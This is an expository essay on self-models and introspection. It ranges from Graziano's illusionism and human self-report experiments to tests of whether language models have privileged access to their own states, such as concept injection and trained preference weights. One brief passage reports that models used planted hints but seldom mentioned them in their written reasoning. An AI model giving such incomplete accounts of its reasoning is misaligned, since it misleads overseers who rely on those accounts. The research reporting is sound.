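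An agent can make errors if it uses its model to answer questions about details the model omits. The robot that kept one correct bit for every ten doors made such errors when it used that bit to state each door's position.

The claim that introspection misleads people about awareness therefore doesn't follow from limited resources alone. The inference needs further premises. One is that people ask questions about awareness that their self-model can't answer, such as whether awareness is physical. This is likely, since people don't need an answer to control their attention.

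Another is that people treat whatever the model leaves out as absent. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared this mistake to a stage trick in which a black cloth hides a woman's head against a black background. The audience doesn't see her head, and so seems to see that she has no head. Armstrong suggested that people similarly go from not being aware that their mental states are brain processes to thinking they are aware that these states are not brain processes. Metzinger's transparency helps explain this, because someone who doesn't know she is using a model has little reason to ask what it omits. The mistake isn't inevitable, though, because she could also answer that she can't tell whether awareness has a mechanism.

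It is sometimes reasonable to assume that what a model omits does not exist. If a railway timetable lists no train at nine, there probably isn't one, because the timetable is supposed to list every train. We would need evidence to know whether people treat their self-models as complete, like a timetable, or as selective, like a street map.

Finally, the resulting belief has to be false. If awareness had no parts, someone who inferred this from a gap in her self-model would be right by luck. Showing that she is wrong requires evidence about what awareness is, which arguments about memory or computing time cannot provide.

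Another argument for misdescription is that a false self-model sometimes works better than a true one. A manufacturer might set a robot's battery gauge to read "empty" at 10 per cent so that the robot always gets back to its charger. Piefke and colleagues' agent also did well with a square that was often in the wrong place. The square would have misled an outside observer who took it as a literal map of the spotlight, but it didn't necessarily mislead the agent, which had learned to combine the square with what it saw.

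### From simplified models to illusionism

Illusionism is the view that consciousness is not what people think it is. Graziano argues that some form of it must be true, because all models in the brain are simplified and inaccurate, and people know about their consciousness only through such a model. He rejects "hard" illusionism, which holds that the model represents nothing, since evolution is unlikely to have produced a resource-intensive model of something that doesn't exist. He prefers the view that attention is real and awareness is a caricature of it. He adds that the same argument would work if the model represented something else, such as a global workspace that broadcasts information around the brain.

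The argument equates "simplified" with "inaccurate", but a simplified description can be true, as Graziano's own example of colour shows. An apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the eye and brain compress into a single colour. Someone who calls the apple red leaves out the spectrum, but what she says is true on any ordinary understanding of "red". She is wrong only if she adds that redness is a simple substance on the apple's skin. A defender of consciousness could likewise say that people are right to report experiences and wrong only in some of their theories about them.

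Graziano also argues that anyone who thinks the brain produces experience as something additional to its physical activity has to explain how that experience affects neurons, since otherwise it could not be the reason people talk about it. This is a serious problem for such views, but less of a problem for physicalists who hold that an experience is a brain process, because a brain process can affect neurons in the usual way. These physicalists can accept that introspection reveals little about what the process is and still hold that the experience is real.

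Other philosophers reject the comparison with ordinary illusions. John Searle argued that for consciousness the appearance is the reality, so someone who seems to herself to be in pain is in pain. Galen Strawson similarly argues that an illusion of having experiences would itself be an experience. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish reply that the illusion consists of judgements and dispositions to react, which need not involve any experience of the kind in dispute. Their opponents answer that this account leaves out what needed explaining.

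Limits on memory and computing time can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept that self-models are coarse. The disagreement between Graziano and a physicalist who believes in experience may be smaller than it looks. Graziano compares the consciousness people describe to a paper map of New York and the real thing to the city. The map leaves out nearly everything about New York but may still show streets in the right places, so people's descriptions of consciousness could likewise be very incomplete and still partly accurate.

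## How accurate self-reports are in people and language models

People's reports of their own awareness are hard to check because researchers have no agreed way to measure awareness without asking them. An experimenter can more easily check the reasons people give for a decision by changing something that might influence the choice, measuring its effect, and comparing the result with those reasons. The same method works for language models, whose internal activity researchers can also measure and change directly.

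### What a fair test requires

A fair test of self-knowledge needs a measured fact about the agent, the agent's own report of that fact, and a prediction by an outsider who has the same behavioural data. The agent has privileged access if it can know the fact better than the outsider. A correct report alone doesn't show privileged access, because the outsider's prediction might be just as accurate.

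A delivery robot that predicts its route from a tally of its past choices will usually be right, but so will a technician with the same tally. Suppose instead that the robot's motor is hot half of the time, and nothing in the robot's behaviour shows when. If the robot reports the motor's condition correctly 90 per cent of the time and the technician only 50 per cent, the robot has privileged access to that condition. A one-bit self-model is enough for this. People seem to have similar access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour.

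The comparison can mislead if the outsider is careless or knows less about the agent's past, because the agent may then do better for that reason alone. Equal accuracy provides no evidence of privileged access but doesn't rule it out, since the agent may have consulted its internal state while the outsider reached the same answer another way.

### The reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed a standard of this kind for people. They held that a person's report shows awareness of what caused their response only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation.

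In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when then asked about it directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to do things such as name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

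Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their responses by judging which causes seem plausible. A stocking's weave seems a plausible reason for liking it, but its position on a table doesn't. They acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper could be right that she chose a pair because it looked sheerer without knowing why it looked sheerer to her.

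An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows included the outside observers that a fair test needs. Women read a long file about a job applicant, and the experimenters varied five facts about her, including whether she had excellent academic qualifications and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and reported how each fact had influenced their judgments. Observers who had not seen the file guessed the influence of each fact from a short description. The table shows correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

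| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. Both groups were inaccurate about the other judgements in much the same way, which fits the idea that they relied on shared beliefs about what influences people. Good academic results are an obvious reason to think someone intelligent, so the shared belief about intelligence happened to be correct.

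But each correlation compares only five facts, so the low figures are imprecise. The correlations are also based on averages across readers. If one woman knew that the coffee had put her off and another knew that it had amused her, averaging would hide what each knew about herself.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people will explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

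Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure was at most 26 per cent when it included swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to detect. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones. Some people praised features that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, while others praised features that only their original choice had, such as a smile when they were looking at a solemn face.

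Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it for taste and smell. Participants chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters then secretly switched the containers before participants sampled their choice again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

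These experiments show that people can build a sincere explanation from whatever is in front of them. They don't show that people do this when the photographs haven't been swapped, since a person looking at the photograph she chose may remember her real reasons. The experiments are evidence that self-reports can fail, but they don't directly test privileged access because they had no outside predictors.

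### Current contents and hidden causes

Ericsson and Herbert Simon, known for his work on bounded rationality, replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for. In their model, information that a person attends to during a task enters short-term memory, and she can report it reliably while it is still there. If the experimenter asks about something she never attended to, such as the cause of a preference, she has to infer the answer.

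Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which people sorted cards and said which rule they were following. In Dulany and O'Connell's study, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In a study by Schwartz, the reasons people gave for placing a card were consistent with the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These reports were much more accurate than those in the stocking study, but stating a rule may lead a person to follow it, so a report can be accurate because it caused the behaviour it describes.

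Ericsson and Simon also expect self-reports to have gaps, because practice makes some processes automatic. The intermediate steps of these processes no longer enter short-term memory, so people can't report them. A delivery robot might similarly record the route it is considering but not how its planner scored that route.

The disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson is smaller than it looks. They accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, often better than an observer could, but deny that people also know the processes that produce their judgements.

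### A newer test with observers

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found more self-knowledge than this denial suggests. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and, for each person separately, calculated the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

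The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which combination of simplifying rules they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

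Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each of them all of one person's choices, and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, while the choosers in those studies, who were not paid for accuracy, averaged 0.80 and 0.57.

This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that an observer can't work out from the choices alone, but it is less clear what they know. Someone who has spent years looking for quiet flats already knows that noise matters to her, and she could report this without any access to how she made the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues found that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. But people of the same age and background can have very different tastes, so this check can't rule out such prior knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested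 a better control, asking people for their weights before they see the options.

The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose and listed every relevant attribute on the screen, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would not suspect.

### Language models that predict their own answers

A language model's training text includes many explanations of human choices and descriptions of language models, so the model can describe itself plausibly without consulting its internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles the stocking study. When the correct answer to every example question in a prompt was in first position, models began to favour that position. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer, and the models used them but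 mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

Binder and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with an outside predictor. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and they trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted it.

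This result suggests that the first model used something its behaviour alone did not reveal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that it may have simulated its own response. For example, a model asked whether its answer to a question would start with a vowel could begin to answer internally and then check the first letter. This would give it an advantage over an outsider, but it wouldn't need a stored description of itself. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), likewise attributes such results to a model's access to its own learned concepts, and doubts that the results show explicit awareness of how it processes information.

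Lindsey also describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues in which models without special training were somewhat good at predicting their own outputs. But they did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would use to make a decision.

Song and colleagues tested models on their own linguistic knowledge by asking them whether sentences were grammatical and comparing the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

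Song and colleagues then studied sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Comsa and Shanahan had counted a model's correct report of its temperature as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature helps cause the report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) calls this a "thin" definition and contrasts it with the "thicker" one that Song and colleagues prefer. In their experiment, a different model could infer the temperature from the same prompt and text at least as accurately as the model that had produced the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that apparent introspection of this kind may be general reasoning about systems like language models. A high temperature tends to make text erratic, and any capable reader can notice that.

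### Trained preferences

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, then asked the models to report the weights. Because the weights were random, a model could not reliably infer them from common opinion about, for example, what matters in a home. Singh and colleagues describe the reports as accurate and the controls as strong.

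Betley and colleagues found something similar with broader tendencies. For example, models that had learned to make risk-seeking decisions could describe this tendency when asked.

Among the results on language models, these come closest to showing a coarse self-model. The models seem to have stored a summary of how they choose, without the details of the calculation. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the reports may draw on such a summary instead of on monitoring at the time of the choice. But an outsider who fitted a formula to enough of a model's choices could probably recover the same weights. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the models can report their own dispositions accurately than that they can do so better than any outsider.

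### Labels taken from a model's own activity

In other experiments, researchers ask a model to report its internal activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used sentences about everyday actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They gave each sentence one of two labels according to the model's activations when it read it. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It often chose the correct label, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

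Singh and colleagues suspected that the labels could be predicted from the sentences alone. If the model's activations differ between kind and unkind actions, it can learn the labels by classifying each action as kind or unkind, without introspecting. When they repeated the test with labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched the ethical content of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier given only the words' numerical codes, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the model.

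They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where a prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome and the model had to rate the strength of its learned belief in Paris as low, medium or high. Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48 per cent. A classifier that saw only two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. Because the classifier did at least as well with less information than the model had, the reports are no evidence of privileged access.

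### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's main experiment avoids this problem by changing the model's activations directly. Researchers find a pattern of activations that represents a concept, add it to the model's activations while the model reads a prompt, and ask whether it notices an "injected thought" and what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so an outsider who reads only the prompt can't tell whether there was one.

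According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections about 20 per cent of the time and almost never reported one when there was none. If half of the trials include an injection, a model that detects 20 per cent of them and gives no false alarms provides about 0.11 bits of information per trial about whether there was one. A "yes" from this model is always right, but after a "no" there is still a 44 per cent chance that the trial included an injection.

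A "yes" shows that something about the injection affected the report, but not that the model represents its own activations as such. Singh and colleagues compare the answer with the output of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Such a rule would work as a detector without a general model of the activations, just as a battery switch can send a robot to its charger without a general model of the battery.

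Researchers tested whether models were detecting injections in particular or anything unusual. In some trials, instead of injecting a concept, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. When the only available answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When "manipulation of the prompt" was added as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

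In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found another limit. The models they studied could detect that something was wrong but could not identify the injected concept. Claude did identify some concepts in Lindsey's experiment. The critical tests used other models, and Singh and colleagues say they could not test the Claude model itself. They conclude that success at Lindsey's task is not enough to show introspection, but they do not claim that the models are incapable of it.

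A model can also register more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a concept into the open model Qwen-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then asked about it later. The model usually denied that anything had happened, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers had shifted, and they carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.17 bits, so up to about half of the information was available even though the model's answers did not express it. The signal weakened in the final layers of the network.

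### A coarse self-model or general knowledge?

An agent with a coarse self-model should be accurate about the facts about itself that it uses and vague about the rest. If an agent relies on general knowledge instead, its reports should be about as accurate as an informed outsider's and contain similar mistakes. The table applies these expectations to the main findings.

| Finding | Explanation it fits best | Reason |
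|---|---|---|
| Readers' reports on the job applicant | General knowledge | Observers gave nearly the same answers, including the wrong ones |
| People's reported weights for homes and films | Coarse self-model | People did better than observers who saw the same choices, and knew their weights better than their methods |
| Models' reports of random trained weights | Coarse self-model | General beliefs could not supply the weights |
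| Models' reports of their temperature | General knowledge | Another model did as well from the same text |
| Labels taken from activations | Inference from the input | A simple classifier did as well without access to the activations |
| Models' predictions of their own answers | Cannot tell | A stored self-model and a simulated answer would both give an advantage |
| Detection of injected concepts | Cannot tell | A record of one's own state and a general response to anything unusual predict similar reports |

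The stocking and choice blindness experiments also don't show which explanation is right, because they did not compare participants with observers. A person with an accurate but coarse self-model might have no record of how position affected her choice, and would then answer from general knowledge if asked. She could switch between her self-model and general knowledge in the same conversation without noticing.

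Reviews of research on language models reach similarly cautious conclusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results mixed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit models only with "quasi-introspection", but their standard is much more demanding. It requires a system to obtain an adequate description of its own relevant structure and simulate its own operation. A model could fall far short of this and still correctly report a few useful facts about itself.

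### Why low accuracy does not show a capacity limit

An agent may report an internal fact inaccurately because its self-model lacks the capacity to represent it, or because the agent had no reason to learn it. Language models learn mainly to predict text and to give answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Describing their own activations correctly rarely helps with either, and training does not reward preserving a distinction that never affects the result.

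Limited capacity is especially unlikely to explain an inaccurate report when the report is short. Whether someone has injected a concept takes only one bit to report, and a large language model can represent far more than that. In the Qwen experiment, the network already contained this information, so the model's denials were not due to a lack of capacity to represent it.

Further training can also greatly improve the reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa (2026), who fine-tuned models, making small adjustments to their connections, so that they could detect injections. The best results were 95.5 per cent accuracy at detecting injections and 71.2 per cent at naming concepts that had not appeared in the training, with no false alarms. We can't compare these figures directly with Claude's 20 per cent, because the models and methods were different.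 But they show that a low score before such training may be due more to a lack of training than to a limit on what the model could do.

Singh and colleagues object that fine-tuning may give a model a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an ability it already had. This is a good reason not to use fine-tuned models as evidence about ordinary ones. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trained models to report low-level internal signals, also says that its results are not evidence for or against privileged access in models without fine-tuning. It suggests training a separate model to predict the reports, which would provide the missing comparison with an outside observer. The objection matters less for the question of capacity, because if a network of the same size can learn to give the report, size was not what prevented the original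 model from giving it.

People may also report inaccurately on themselves more from lack of practice than from lack of capacity. Nisbett and Wilson note that people rarely find out whether their explanations of their own behaviour are wrong. Someone who blames her insomnia on stress can always find some stress to blame, and if she sleeps well during a stressful week, she can decide that she was exhausted. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes testing whether people fail to report some mental processes only because they don't attend to them. For example, researchers could train one group to attend to how they choose, and see whether they became more accurate at reporting how much weight they gave each factor. An improvement would show that the missing information had been available to them. A lack of improvement would be inconclusive, because the training might have been too short or of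 the wrong kind.

To show that capacity limits the accuracy of self-reports, researchers would have to train models of several sizes to report the same internal fact until further training no longer helped. If the small models then levelled off at lower accuracy than the large ones, capacity would be a likely explanation. The fact would have to be equally complex in every model, because a larger network has more internal activity to describe.
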